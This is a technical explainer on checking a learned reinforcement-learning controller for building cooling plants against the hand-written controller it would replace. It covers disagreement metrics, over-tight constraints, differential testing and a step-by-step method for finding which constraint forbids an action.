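# Checking a learned controller's decisions against those of the controller it would replace

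## What is compared, and what a disagreement can mean

A controller reads the condition of a system and decides what the system should do next. Many controllers in service follow rules that engineers wrote by hand, and many others are people. Engineers can also have a computer learn a controller from data by searching for decisions that score well on some measure. The incumbent is the controller in use today, and the learned controller, or agent, is the candidate to replace it. Before replacing the incumbent, engineers can give both controllers the same situations and study the cases in which they decide differently.

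This comparison takes little extra work, since the learned controller can use readings that the existing one has already used. The results are harder to interpret, because a disagreement can reveal a mistake by either controller but can also occur when neither has made one.

### A cooling plant as the example

Large buildings often cool their air with chilled water. Big refrigeration machines called chillers remove heat from the water returning from the building, and cooling towers outside release that heat into the air. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind, Google and the equipment firm Trane tried a learned controller on two such cooling plants. Their system gives a simple example of each term needed here.

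The **state** is the information the controller has about the plant at a given moment. Here it was 50 values, such as temperatures, water flow and which machines were on, refreshed every five minutes. An **action** is one complete set of commands. Each action had 12 parts, some of them counts (how many chillers to run, from zero to three) and some of them setpoints. A setpoint is a target that a simpler device tries to reach, so a chiller with a setpoint of 44°F adjusts itself until its water leaves at 44°F. A **policy** is the rule a controller uses to turn a state into an action. The incumbent's policy was the Sequence of Operations, a hand-written set of rules based on experience and basic physics. The agent's policy came from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from recorded actions and their consequences which actions earn the most **reward**. The reward here was the negative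 of the energy the plant used in five minutes, so using less energy scored higher.

On that measure alone, the best plan is to switch everything off, so the agent also needs **constraints**. An action constraint limits what the agent may command, for example to a chiller setpoint no higher than 42°F, and software can check it before the command goes out. An observation constraint limits later sensor readings, for example by requiring a certain water temperature to stay at or below 45°F over the coming minutes. This kind can only be checked in advance by prediction, because the weather and the building's occupants also affect the water.

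The agent had to satisfy 59 action constraints and 24 observation constraints. At each step it generated up to 100,000 candidate actions that satisfied all the action constraints, removed those it predicted would break an observation constraint, and usually took the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for uncertainty. With so many limits, the written constraints can forbid actions that the building's managers would accept, which is called over-constraint.

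### Counting disagreements

A disagreement is a state in which the two controllers choose actions that differ by more than a stated tolerance. For discrete commands, the tolerance is zero, so running two chillers instead of three is a disagreement. For temperature setpoints, engineers set a tolerance τ above zero, because 44.0°F and 44.1°F are the same decision for any practical purpose.

The equipment sets a lower limit on τ. It cannot follow arbitrarily fine commands, so the plant's configuration fixed a step size for each setpoint, and the agent could move only by whole steps. If the band were narrower than one step, most of the disagreements counted would come from rounding. How much wider the band should be depends on how far a setpoint can move before energy use or comfort changes by an amount that matters.

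When an action has many parts, counting a difference in any part as a disagreement inflates the count. If each of 12 commands differed in 5% of states, independently of the others, at least one command would differ in about 46% of states (1 − 0.95¹²). The same data could then be reported as disagreement in almost half of states or as 95% agreement on each command. A count for each command is more useful than one for the whole action.

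Some mismatches should not be counted. In 5% of its decisions, the cooling agent explored by choosing at random among promising but uncertain actions to gather data. A mismatch on one of these decisions is not evidence about which action the agent rated best. The agent also always issued commands for both of the plant's operating modes, and the plant ignored those that did not apply, so even a large difference between two controllers on an ignored setpoint would not affect the plant.

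### Same state, or same total

Engineers can compare the controllers' individual decisions or the combined effect of those decisions, such as total energy use. Luo and colleagues did both. To measure the combined effect, they let the two controllers run the plant on alternate days and compared energy use in hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. The owner pays for the total energy used, but that total does not show which decisions produced a saving.

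Current work on testing learned agents often compares totals too. In *Learning from the Test*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) start the agent under test and a second, "challenger" agent from the same initial state in a simulator. They report a fault whenever the challenger's total reward is higher by more than a threshold δ. Across five simulated control tasks, they found an average of 2,518 faults per task. They set δ to zero throughout, so this figure counts every shortfall, however slight, and doesn't show how large each one was. The method also assumes that the simulator and the agent are deterministic, whereas in a building, two runs that start on similar mornings can differ because a cloud passed over.

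Two controllers with equal totals can still make different decisions. In the cooling plant, towers that work harder use more power but send colder water to the chillers, which then need less. Total power is lowest at some tower setpoint x\*, and near x\* it follows a shallow curve, roughly P(x) = P\* + k(x − x\*)², where P\* is the lowest total and k is a positive constant. The plant therefore draws about the same power whether a controller holds the setpoint two degrees above x\* or two degrees below, so two controllers can disagree by four degrees and still have equal totals. Totals can also hide offsetting errors, as when one controller does better on cool nights and worse on hot afternoons. A total from a mild season gives almost no information about how either controller would handle a heatwave.

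In reinforcement learning, the action value Q(s, a) is the total reward expected from taking action a in state s and following a fixed policy from then on. The difference between Q for the agent's action and Q for the incumbent's measures how much a disagreement matters. This difference depends on which policy is followed afterwards, since an unusual action may increase the total reward only if the same controller also chooses the later actions. The true Q is unknown, and the agent's own estimate is a poor basis for judging the disagreement, because the agent chose its action largely on the strength of that estimate.

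Comparing decisions also requires that both controllers be given the same state. Once two controllers have acted differently, the plants they run are in different conditions, so their later choices respond to different states. Comparing one controller's log from Monday with the other's from Tuesday therefore does not compare their policies. To do that, engineers have to feed the same stream of states to both.

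### Why two controllers differ, and how to tell

Suppose the incumbent sets a chiller to 46°F, the agent chooses 43°F, and the comparison allows a difference of one degree. The agent or the incumbent may have made a mistake. A constraint may prevent the agent from choosing 46°F. The two may have different information or different aims, or both settings may be equally good. The log entry looks the same in every case, and a single disagreement can have more than one of these causes.

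The easiest explanation to test is that a constraint barred the agent from choosing 46°F. Engineers rerun the agent on the recorded state without the constraints and check whether it now chooses 46°F, which doesn't involve the building's equipment. If it does, a constraint caused the disagreement, but people who know the building must judge whether that constraint is wrong. Luo and colleagues found several cases in which the incumbent had taken actions that the agent would also have taken if its constraints had allowed them, and they worked with Trane to relax the constraints.

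The controllers may also disagree because they have different information. The cooling agent used 50 of the 176 measurements available, so a rule in the incumbent could easily depend on a reading the agent never received. A human operator may also have information the agent lacks, such as that a conference will fill the hall at two o'clock. One can test this by giving both controllers the same information and seeing whether their choices converge. Adding an input to a learned controller usually means retraining it, so it is often simpler to hold the reading constant for the incumbent. If the incumbent is a human, one can ask what they would have chosen without the extra information.

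When the two controllers have different aims, both actions need to be scored on both objectives. If each controller's action scores better on its own objective, the disagreement is over what the plant should optimize. The agent's reward counted only energy. An operator trying to keep an old chiller running through its last summer would use some extra energy to reduce wear on the machine, and further training on the same reward would not teach the agent to make that trade-off.

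To show that two actions are equally good, engineers have to try both from the same state or closely matched ones, and follow the results for long enough. They can repeat a state exactly in a simulator, but on a real plant they can only alternate between the two actions. They also need to decide beforehand how small a difference counts as none. Without that margin, finding no difference after three days may only mean that the trial was too short.

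The remaining possibility is that a controller made a mistake, and the evidence for that has to come from outside both controllers. For the agent, one check is whether its model gets known physics right. Luo and colleagues took a recorded state, changed a single command (from two running chillers to one, for example) and compared the predicted change in energy use with the change they expected from past data and engineering knowledge. Two chillers use more energy than one at a load of around 200 tons (a ton of cooling is about 3.5 kilowatts), but less at 800 tons. Early versions of the model predicted no change, which meant that they had not learned what the command does. For a rule-based incumbent, the corresponding check is to find the rule that fired and see whether the assumption behind it holds in that state.

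A disagreement can make the wrong controller appear to be at fault, as one case from the cooling plant shows. The agent set a chiller to 47°F, although the upper limit for the supply water was 45°F. The limit applied to a sensor in the main supply pipe, while the chiller used its own sensor, which read 2°F higher for nearly the same water. A setpoint of 45°F therefore produced a reading of 43°F at the main sensor, colder than the building required, and a setpoint of 47°F produced exactly 45°F. Luo and colleagues count this among the improvements the agent found. They may well be right, but the gap between the sensors does not show which one has drifted. If the main sensor was reading 2°F low, the building was getting water at 47°F, above the limit. Checking this requires a calibrated thermometer, because comparing the two controllers further cannot show which sensor is correct.

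### The oracle problem

Software testers faced the same difficulty long before anyone proposed letting a learned controller run a building. Testing a program means giving it an input and judging the output, which requires some way to tell right outputs from wrong ones. Testers call this an oracle. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace the term to a 1978 work by William Howden. They distinguish a practical oracle, which may give no verdict on some cases and a wrong one on others, from the "ground truth", an imagined oracle that always gives the right answer and that testers almost never have. The gap between the two is widest for programs that people write because they don't know the answer, such as a controller that is supposed to find better settings than its designers could.

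One way around the gap is to run a second program. Powell, Arlat and colleagues trace the idea of catching errors through dissimilar computations to Dionysius Lardner's nineteenth-century analysis of Charles Babbage's mechanical computers. Davis and Weyuker called an independently written version of the program under test a pseudo-oracle. If the two programs' outputs differ and only one answer is right, at least one output is wrong. With more versions, testers can take a vote. In the Knight and Leveson experiment, which Knight (1987) summarises in *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*, students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, and the researchers ran each program on a million random inputs. An incumbent and an agent are only two versions, so a vote can't settle a disagreement between them, and an error they share produces no disagreement.

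*Using Back-to-Back Testing for a Regression Test and Porting* (Vouk, 1990) examined the practice for checking a changed program and for moving one to a new machine. The method's common name, differential testing, comes from *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998). McKeeman worked at Digital Equipment Corporation on compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. His team generated random C programs, gave each to several compilers and kept those that gave different results. Software then cut each of these programs from some 500 or 600 lines to a few, and a person judged whether the remainder exposed a fault. The method has since spread well beyond compilers. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing* (Gulzar, Zhu and Han) describes its use at Google, where engineers run two versions of a program on the same input.

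Several of McKeeman's observations also apply to controllers. He warned that two results can differ and both be correct, because the C standard leaves some choices to the compiler. He had decimal values printed to only a few significant digits so that rounding differences would not show up as faults, which works like a tolerance band. Most of the bugs his team found were in the compilers they used for comparison. The team discarded any test that crashed one of those compilers, since other firms' bugs were not its concern. A plant's engineers cannot ignore faults in the incumbent controller, because it is running their plant.

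The analogy is weaker here because the replacement has a different purpose. McKeeman recommended differential testing for retiring an old compiler, where customers depend on the old behaviour, so any difference is a problem even when the new result is the correct one. Barr and colleagues note that regression testing, the routine check that an update has broken nothing, similarly assumes that the previous version can serve as the oracle for whatever was meant to stay the same. A building owner, however, buys a learned controller hoping that it will behave differently from the incumbent. The incumbent's choices remain a fair standard where the two ought to agree, such as on keeping equipment within safe limits. In the states where the owner hopes for a saving, a disagreement could mean either that the learned controller has improved on the incumbent or that it has made a mistake.

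## A field report from two commercial cooling plants

The trials behind the cooling example ran for three months each at two sites in 2021. One plant cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other cooled a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Luo and colleagues regularly compared the agent's decisions with those of the incumbent controller to check that the agent was working and to learn where its savings came from. Most of the trouble in these trials came from the plant and its written limits. Newer controllers use other algorithms but would have to obey the same limits.

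### Who decided what

Each plant had a building management system, the computer that passes commands to the equipment. Engineers had modified it to take commands from either the Sequence of Operations or the agent. The Sequence of Operations had control by default, and an operator had to flip a switch to hand control to the agent. Control went back automatically if the agent broke a constraint by more than a tolerable amount or failed to produce an action, and people on either side of the project could also switch it back by hand. The management system also ran its own safety checks and could change a command before it reached the equipment, so a comparison of the two policies has to use the agent's recommendations rather than the commands the equipment received.

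The agent's 12 commands covered most of the plant. At one site, three commands gave each of the three chillers a setpoint between 40°F and 52°F, and a fourth set how many chillers ran. Two more set the number of cooling towers and their water temperature. Four set the flow and number of the tower-side pumps and the pressure and number of the building-side pumps. The last two applied to free cooling, in which cold weather cools the water while the chillers' compressors stay off.

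Luo and colleagues set the number of chillers with hand-written rules, based on engineering knowledge and past data, and left the other commands to the learned model. A chiller could not switch on or off more than once every two hours, so before stopping one, the agent needed to predict whether the others could cope for that long. The model predicted only 15 minutes ahead. When the agent and the incumbent chose different numbers of chillers, the difference came from two sets of hand-written rules, so it is not evidence about what the model had learned.

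### How the agent reached a decision

The model was an ensemble of ten neural networks with the same design and different random starting weights. Each network took the state and one candidate action, and predicted the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes. For each observation constraint, it also predicted the highest or lowest reading the sensor would reach in that time. The training data probably included similar cases if the ten predictions are close together, but widely scattered predictions are little better than guesses.

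Every five minutes, software built a list of candidate actions. Trying only four values for each continuous setpoint would give some 10 million combinations, and the agent had about a minute to decide. The software therefore checked the action constraints as it added each command, which left around 100,000 combinations. If more than that remained, it removed some at random. Most candidates were close to the previous settings, and a few were further away.

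The observation constraints came next. For a sensor with an upper limit u, a candidate stayed on the list only if

μ + ασ ≤ u,

where μ is the average of the ten predictions, σ is their standard deviation and α is a safety factor, which Luo and colleagues set to 1. Suppose the limit is 45°F and the networks predict 44.6°F on average with a standard deviation of 0.6°F. The sum is 45.2°F, so the software removes the candidate even though the model's best guess is within the limit. The penalty for uncertainty in the final choice worked the same way, by adding α times the standard deviation to each remaining candidate's predicted energy use.

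So an action could be excluded simply because the plant had seldom tried it, even if nobody had forbidden it and the model expected it to be acceptable. This may have happened to the incumbent's usual actions. Luo and colleagues had about ten times as much data from the incumbent as from the agent, but they trained the model on the agent's data alone. The incumbent followed fixed rules and kept repeating the same commands, so its log didn't let the model separate the effect of one command from another. A model trained only on the agent's data could be least certain about settings that the incumbent used every day.

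### Limits that were too tight

The facility managers could tell whether a situation was acceptable when they saw it, but they had never had to list every limit in advance as inequalities. They worked with the researchers and Trane to write the 83 constraints specifically for the agent, and some were awkward to express. The limit on one water temperature used nested minimums and maximums over six other quantities, some of which changed over time. The constraints also interacted, so a limit that was sensible alone could be too strict when combined with another.

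Luo and colleagues detected over-constraint in two ways. At some steps, no candidate survived the filters, so the plant went back to the Sequence of Operations. The engineers then worked out which constraints conflicted and fixed them with Trane. This check is automatic, but it catches only constraints that together rule out every candidate. If the only surviving candidate is a poor one, the agent takes it and the software raises no alarm.

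The regular comparison with the incumbent caught the less obvious cases, in which the incumbent had taken an action that the agent would have chosen if its constraints had allowed it. The incumbent's use of the action suggests that the building could tolerate it, since people had been living with the results. The constraint was also forcing the agent to take an action that it estimated to be worse, so relaxing the constraint would have changed the agent's decision in that state.

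This is decent evidence that a constraint is wrong, but not proof, because the incumbent may have been breaking a limit that ought to hold. Luo and colleagues report no case in which the comparison led them to keep a constraint and correct the incumbent instead. There may have been none, but a team looking for ways to save energy has more reason to notice limits that are too strict than rules that are too lax.

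The comparison could also reveal only constraints that forbade actions the incumbent had taken, and many of the incumbent's commands hardly varied. If a constraint forbade a setting the incumbent never used, the comparison would have missed it, even if that setting could have saved a lot of energy.

Some faulty observation limits caused no disagreement between the controllers. For one of the live trials, Luo and colleagues plotted how often each controller satisfied each observation constraint. The rates were similar, and at times both controllers broke limits that had been set too tight. The team again worked with Trane to correct them. Engineers who looked only for differences between the two controllers would have missed this, so it is worth checking both against the written limits as well. A shared breach can also occur because the plant is too small to meet a correct limit on a hot afternoon,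 or because both controllers have the same fault, so someone who knows the building has to determine the cause.

### Colder tower water

The comparison revealed differences in strategy as well as faulty constraints. The clearest difference was in how the two controllers handled condenser water, which carries heat from the chillers to the cooling towers. The existing controller had only coarse rules for balancing tower power against chiller power, and the agent often chose very different setpoints.

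To show the effect, Luo and colleagues picked out a few moments with similar building load, supply-water temperature, number of running chillers and wet-bulb temperature (the lowest temperature to which evaporation can cool water in the current weather). In these data the incumbent's setpoint was constant, while the agent's varied and was lower on average. The plant drew less total power when the setpoint was lower. A few points chosen after the event are weak evidence, but the physics is well understood and the effect goes in the expected direction, so the agent probably found a real saving.

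A learned controller may not have been needed to find it. A rule that keeps the condenser water a few degrees above the wet-bulb temperature is a modest improvement on a fixed setpoint. The matched data can't show whether the incumbent already had such a rule, because all the points have a similar wet-bulb temperature, so the rule's setpoint would look nearly constant too.

Zhao, Gammulle and Fernando (2026), in *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?*, tested this choice in a simulated plant for a Brisbane office building. They compared a fixed setpoint, a hand-written wet-bulb rule and a learned agent that also chose how many chillers to run. As a reference, they tried every candidate action in each hour and kept the cheapest.

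| Controller | Energy used in one summer week |
|---|---|
| Fixed setpoint of 29.4°C | 12,225 kWh |
| Wet-bulb temperature plus 4°C | 12,030 kWh |
| Learned agent | 11,865 kWh |
| Hourly search | 11,871 kWh |

The agent narrowly beat the search, which was not a strict bound because it optimised each hour separately. Zhao and colleagues plotted the agent's decisions and found it had learned essentially the rule engineers already use. It kept the water about 4°C above the wet-bulb temperature and started the second chiller at a load of about 720 kW. The hand-written rule alone achieved a little over half of the agent's saving. The remaining gap was 1.3%, about the size of the simulation's error.

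If the existing controller in the 2021 trials held its condenser water at a fixed temperature, the owner could perhaps have achieved much of this part of the saving by rewriting one rule. A disagreement can show that the existing controller is doing something badly without showing that the agent is the simplest fix.

### A setpoint above the limit

The other difference that Luo and colleagues describe in detail is the 47°F chiller setpoint that met a 45°F limit because two sensors disagreed. When only one chiller is running, all the water in the main supply pipe comes from it, so the chiller and pipe sensors should give the same reading. Often they didn't, and at one point the relationship between the readings jumped because somebody had recalibrated the chiller sensors. Part of the gap may be a real temperature difference, since the sensors sit at slightly different places in the plant.

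The agent could use the gap between the two sensors because its model learned from data how a chiller setpoint affects the main sensor. A hand-written rule that sends 45°F to the chiller assumes that the sensors agree. The learned relationship helps while the gap lasts, but after a recalibration, a setpoint of 47°F could produce water at 47°F, two degrees over the limit, until the model learned the new relationship. Luo and colleagues retrained the model daily, but each day added only about 300 new samples.

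The case also shows that it matters where engineers place a limit. Here they had placed it on a sensor reading. If they had placed it on the command, as an action constraint that no chiller setpoint may exceed 45°F, the agent could never have chosen 47°F. The comparison with the incumbent wouldn't have exposed that constraint either, because the incumbent was not using 47°F.

### What the savings measure

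In the alternate-day comparison of energy use, the researchers discarded the two hours after each handover so that one controller's effects did not count towards the other's result. They then averaged the differences between matched hours, weighting each combination of outdoor temperature and building load by the time the plant spent in it. The agent used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, matches the 9% to the campus and the 13% to the mixed-use complex, based on the order in which Luo and colleagues list them. He also classes the work as two live field experiments, well short of a broad and lasting rollout.

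The incumbent controller was a stronger baseline than most plants would have, because engineers had tuned its rules while preparing the sites for the trials. The agent saved more energy in cooler weather and at lower loads, but it still did better than the incumbent in hot weather with a heavy load. Luo and colleagues suggest that the savings shrink because a controller has fewer choices when the equipment is running close to capacity.

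The savings also grew as the trial went on. Luo and colleagues suggest this may be because the model had more data, the team fixed software during the evaluation, and autumn weather left more room to optimise. The team also made several changes to the software that turned the agent's actions into raw equipment commands. The relaxed constraints may have helped too, but nobody knows by how much. The paper contains no ablations, which are tests that remove one component to see what it contributed, because the team did not have time to run two versions of the agent side by side through a range of weather.

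The 9% and 13% are results for the whole project, including the hand-written chiller rules, data cleaning, software fixes and corrected limits, so they do not measure the benefit of comparing decisions. A direct test would have alternated between the original and relaxed constraints, with the same agent under both.

The report also lacks the numbers needed to judge how productive the comparison was. An agent that decides every five minutes makes about 13,000 decisions in three months of alternate days. Luo and colleagues say they found wrongly barred actions "several times", but they don't give a count, list the constraints they relaxed, or say by how much they relaxed them. They also don't say how many disagreements they examined, how many turned out to be the agent's mistakes, or how they matched the states in which the two controllers acted. An engineer at another plant therefore can't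 tell whether to expect a bad constraint in every ten disagreements or in every thousand.

All the authors worked for the companies that built the agent or supplied the existing controller. That is a reason for some caution about the strategies they present as improvements. It matters less for the over-constraint finding, where they in effect admit that they and their partners specified the task badly.

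### What later studies compare

Published evidence from working plants is still modest, and *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that it has not kept up with the sophistication of the algorithms. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues ran one substantial live test, described in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They let an agent control the fans and water valves of air-cooling units in a commercial data centre. Over 2,000 hours of experiments, they report savings of 14% to 21% in cooling energy and no violations of safety or operating limits.

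These headline results are totals, and the design would make it hard to search for barred actions. Zhan and colleagues put the temperature limits into the reward, which falls as the air in front of the servers approaches or passes a threshold. This reward discourages actions without forbidding any. If the threshold is too low or the penalty too heavy, engineers will see only that the agent cools more than it needs to, and they will have no rejected candidate action to help them find the cause.

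Musgrave, Bhattacharjee and Saha (2025), in *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management*, studied four chillers that cool nine buildings at an Australian university. The existing rules keep the supply water at about 6°C in working hours and adjust its flow as demand changes. The agent plans the flow from a 24-hour forecast. Reported electricity use over a two-month evaluation was 66.49 MWh for the agent and 92.35 MWh for the rules, a saving of 28%. The paper describes no period in which the agent ran the plant, so the agent's figure presumably depends on the demand forecasts and the chiller power curves fitted to past data.

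The published averages roughly show where the 28% saving came from. The chillers delivered 8.81 units of cooling per unit of electricity under the agent and 8.03 under the rules, which would save about 9% for the same amount of cooling. The rest would have to come from supplying about a fifth less cooling. This estimate is approximate because an average over time gives quiet hours as much weight as busy ones. Musgrave and colleagues attribute part of the saving to a closer match between supply and demand. But the old rules may have been overcooling the buildings, or the model may underestimate how much cooling they need, and the totals would look the same either way. Comparing hour-by-hour decisions with indoor temperatures would help to distinguish these explanations.

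The agent also broke one constraint more often than the rules did. The constraint was that a running chiller should carry at least 20% of its rated load. Musgrave and colleagues say that the breaches were short and occurred when demand was below 300 kW, but they give no counts. They still conclude that the agent kept to the constraints better overall.

Comparing individual decisions would have been easy and useful here. Three of the chillers are rated at 1,700 kW, so each needs a load of at least 340 kW to stay above the 20% limit. The fourth is rated at 710 kW and needs only 142 kW. At a demand of 300 kW, the small chiller alone would have run at 42%, well above the limit. Listing which chillers each controller ran in those hours would show whether the agent overlooked this option. It might also explain how the rules avoided the breaches. There was too little past data on the small chiller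 to fit its power curve, which suggests that the rules seldom used it. They may have kept the large chillers above 20% by producing more cooling than the buildings needed, in which case some of the waste that the agent removed had also prevented breaches.

A few studies do look at the decisions themselves. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid-cooled data centres, analyses how controllers distribute cooling over time. The learned agents sent cooling to the groups of servers that were producing heat, while the rule-based baseline sent some to idle groups and let temperatures drift out of range. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests candidate policies in a digital twin, a computer model that is kept up to date with live sensor data. Experts check the results before a policy reaches the real plant. The paper reports energy savings of up to 4.09% over conventional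 control.

The simulations by Zhao and colleagues provide the strongest check because they compare both controllers with an independent reference search. In one simulated plant, the decision was how cold to make the chilled water. Engineers commonly let it get warmer when conditions allow, since that makes the chiller more efficient. In this plant, however, warmer water needed more pumping and eventually more fan power, and two common rules of this type used slightly more energy than a fixed setpoint. The agent did the opposite of the rules, making the water colder as the load rose, from about 7.75°C to about 5.6°C, and the search chose the same pattern. The disagreement therefore exposed a fault in the rules, but correcting it saved only 0.18% over a fixed setpoint, too little to rank the controllers with any confidence.

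With a storage tank added, the agent charged the tank at midday, when electricity was cheap, and cut the weekly cost by 7.8%, against 6.3% for the best rule. But part of the bill depended on the single highest hour of demand. The rule held that peak to 209 kW, while the agent let it reach 275 kW, only slightly below the 279 kW of a plant with no storage. An owner would prefer the agent on weekly cost alone, but after seeing the decisions might keep the rule's cap on the peak and add midday charging to it. A second training run of the same agent saved only 4.0%, so the agent's lead on cost was not dependable.

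In some designs, the existing controller's rules shape the learned agent before the two are compared. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) examines an agent that ran a heating network at a research factory. Its designers derived the available actions from the existing rules, with three options for each of four components, or 81 combinations. This helped the agent run stably, though it performed much worse than it had in simulation. Lademann and colleagues acknowledge that restricting the actions this way can exclude the best solution.

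One of the agent's limits looks stricter than the equipment manufacturer's. The factory has two units that burn gas to produce heat and electricity, and their manufacturer asks that runs last at least three hours on average. The designers made three hours the minimum for every run. The agent therefore could not run a unit for five hours and then for two, even though those runs average three and a half hours.

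## How to find out whether an action is wrongly forbidden

Anyone can question the factory's three-hour rule by comparing it with the manufacturer's advice. The cooling agent is harder to check by reading, because 83 written limits, a margin for uncertainty and a sampled list of candidates could each prevent it from choosing an ordinary action. Engineers can instead take an action that the incumbent chose and trace it through the agent's software to find where it is excluded. Luo and colleagues found over-tight constraints by comparing the two controllers' decisions, but they don't give the steps, so the procedure below is derived from their description of the algorithm.

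### Tracing one action through the filters

1. Pick a logged state in which the incumbent was in control. Load what the agent would have used at that moment, including the previous settings, the limits in force and that day's version of the model.
2. Round the incumbent's action to the nearest one that the agent could command, since the agent moves each setpoint in fixed steps.
3. Generate the agent's candidate list and note whether it contains this action. If it doesn't, add the action by hand and carry on.
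4. Test the action against every constraint, without stopping at the first rejection. Record how far it misses each limit. For observation constraints, record the average prediction and the margin for uncertainty separately.
5. Lift the filters that rejected the action, one at a time and then all together. Each time, rerun the agent's final choice with random exploration switched off.

The live software discards a candidate action as soon as one constraint rejects it. This saves time but identifies only one of the constraints responsible. If two constraints forbid the same action, relaxing only one of them leaves the action forbidden, so step 4 has to test every constraint.

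Removing a filter also allows actions other than the incumbent's, and the agent may prefer one of them. The filter is then still changing the agent's decision, but the log may contain no evidence about how the plant responds to that action.

If the incumbent's action passes every filter and the agent still ranks it lower, the agent isn't over-constrained in that state. The ranking is then worth rerunning without the uncertainty penalty on energy use, because that penalty can lower an unfamiliar action's rank without forbidding it.

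An action can be missing from the agent's options for four reasons, and each needs a different repair.

| Why the action is missing | Evidence from the replay | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Written action constraint | A command breaks an inequality, whatever the model predicts | Correct the inequality with people who know the plant |
| Predicted breach of an observation constraint | The average prediction is already past the limit | Compare it with the logged reading, then fix the model or the limit |
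| Margin for uncertainty | The average is within the limit, but the average plus the margin is not | Gather data on that action or recalibrate the margin |
| Candidate list | The action passes every filter once someone adds it | Change how the software generates candidates |

Before engineers discuss relaxing a written action constraint, they should check its number, its unit and the sensor it uses. Luo and colleagues found sensors that reported in different units from the constants in the constraint definitions. Relaxing a limit with that fault would allow the action but leave the fault uncorrected.

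When the model predicts a breach, engineers can largely check the prediction against the log, because the incumbent actually took the action. They can compare the model's 15-minute prediction with the logged reading. If the plant stayed within the limit, the prediction was wrong. If it didn't, the prediction was right, and the remaining question is whether the limit itself is right. This check is most reliable when the incumbent held its settings steady for those 15 minutes, because a further change could have affected the reading.

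The margin for uncertainty reflects only the spread of the ten networks' predictions, and their average can still be wrong when they all agree. Engineers can test the margin on data the model has not seen. If the spread matched the size of the errors, and the errors followed a bell curve, about 84% of readings would fall below the average plus one standard deviation. If 99% do, the margin is too wide. Collecting more data on the action is a better fix than lowering the safety factor α, which applies to every observation constraint and to the energy score. Adding some of the incumbent's records to the training set might help at the settings it used every day, but it could also bring back the problem that led the team to leave them out.

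An action can be missing from the candidate list because the software seldom proposed large moves from the previous settings, or because the list was randomly cut to 100,000 candidates. With 200,000 candidates before the cut, any given action had an even chance of being removed. The hand-written chiller rules also excluded every combination with a different number of chillers, so they need their own review. A simple fix for the sampling losses is to always include the incumbent's proposed action on the list.

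### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers and builds on the earlier case, in which the supply water had a limit of 45.0°F and a predicted peak of 44.6°F. Adding a margin of 0.6°F brought the total to 45.2°F, so the action was forbidden. A margin of 0.3°F would have brought it to only 44.9°F, and the action would have been allowed. This time, the incumbent controller took the action.

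Suppose the margin is 0.6°F and the action passes every other filter. Engineers turn off this one filter and compare the energy scores, which already include the penalty for uncertainty. The barred action scores 400 kW and the best permitted action scores 414 kW. Lower is better, so the agent would have taken the barred action unless another newly admitted candidate scored below 400 kW. By the model's estimate, the margin adds 14 kW in this state, or a little over 3%.

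The limit was correct in this example, so the margin is what needs fixing. Raising the limit to 45.2°F would admit the action, but on another day it would also admit one with a prediction of 45.1°F and a margin of 0.1°F, which is likely, according to the model, to break the real limit.

The log might then show that the water peaked at 44.5°F after the incumbent's action. This supports the prediction, but one good outcome doesn't show that the margin is too wide, because the margin is meant for cases where the prediction is wrong. A fair test would be to collect every logged state in which the margin alone barred the incumbent's action and count how often the water stayed below 45.0°F.

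If the barred action had scored 420 kW, lifting the filter would not have changed the agent's choice. The margin might still be badly set, but this state would give no reason to investigate it. The 14 kW saving is an estimate for an action that the model has little data on, and only a trial can confirm it.

### When no action survives

When the filters remove every candidate, the agent may have missed a narrow band of permitted settings that falls between its samples. Engineers working from a log don't have the agent's one-minute deadline, so they can try a much finer list of settings before concluding that the constraints are at fault.

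If the finer list is also empty, some group of constraints is in conflict. It is useful to find a minimal group, in which removing any single constraint would make at least one action available. A simple way to find one is to start with all the constraints and remove them one at a time, leaving each constraint out if there is still no permitted action and putting it back if an action appears. The constraints that remain after one pass form a minimal conflicting group.

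In an invented example, a chiller's setpoint must be at least 42°F, at most 44°F, and within 1°F of the previous setting, which was 46°F. No setpoint satisfies all three rules. Removing the 42°F minimum doesn't help, so it stays out. With the minimum left out, removing the 44°F maximum allows 45°F to 47°F, so the maximum goes back. Removing the limit on changes instead allows every setpoint at or below 44°F, so that limit goes back too. The conflict is between the maximum and the limit on changes, so there is no need to discuss the minimum.

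One pass over 83 constraints takes 83 tests, but testing them in a different order can produce a different set, and the result may not be the smallest. To find the smallest set, engineers can record which constraints reject each candidate and look for the fewest constraints that together reject every candidate. This search generally gets slow as the number of constraints grows. However, most real conflicts probably involve two or three constraints, and a computer can quickly try all 3,403 pairs of the 83 constraints, then all 91,881 triples.

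Once the conflicting rules are known, a good first step in choosing which to relax is to check which ones the incumbent's action breaks, because the plant goes back to the incumbent in exactly these states. The action must break at least one, since no action satisfies them all. If the incumbent was holding the chiller at 46°F, it was exceeding the 44°F maximum, and somebody should ask what that maximum is for. After one conflict is fixed, it is worth repeating the search, since the first conflict can hide a second.

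If an agent plans several steps ahead, a conflict at one step can also rule out actions at earlier steps. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat a state with no permitted action as one that a controller must never enter. They then forbid any action that is certain to lead there, and repeat this until nothing changes. With such an agent, a mistaken limit on a hot afternoon could rule out sensible actions that morning, and the trace would point to a rule that looks unrelated.

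### Before relaxing a limit

There are several reasons why the incumbent's use of an action for years doesn't prove that the action is safe.

The log may not show the harm an action caused, because compressor wear builds up over seasons and tenants who are too warm phone the front desk. The plant may also never have carried out the recorded command, because the building management system can alter commands before they reach the equipment.

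An action's safety also depends on what the controller does next. Letting the water warm up may be safe if the incumbent always starts another chiller afterwards, but may not be if the agent waits instead. The agent may also use the action far more often, since an optimiser tends to settle at the edge of its limits.

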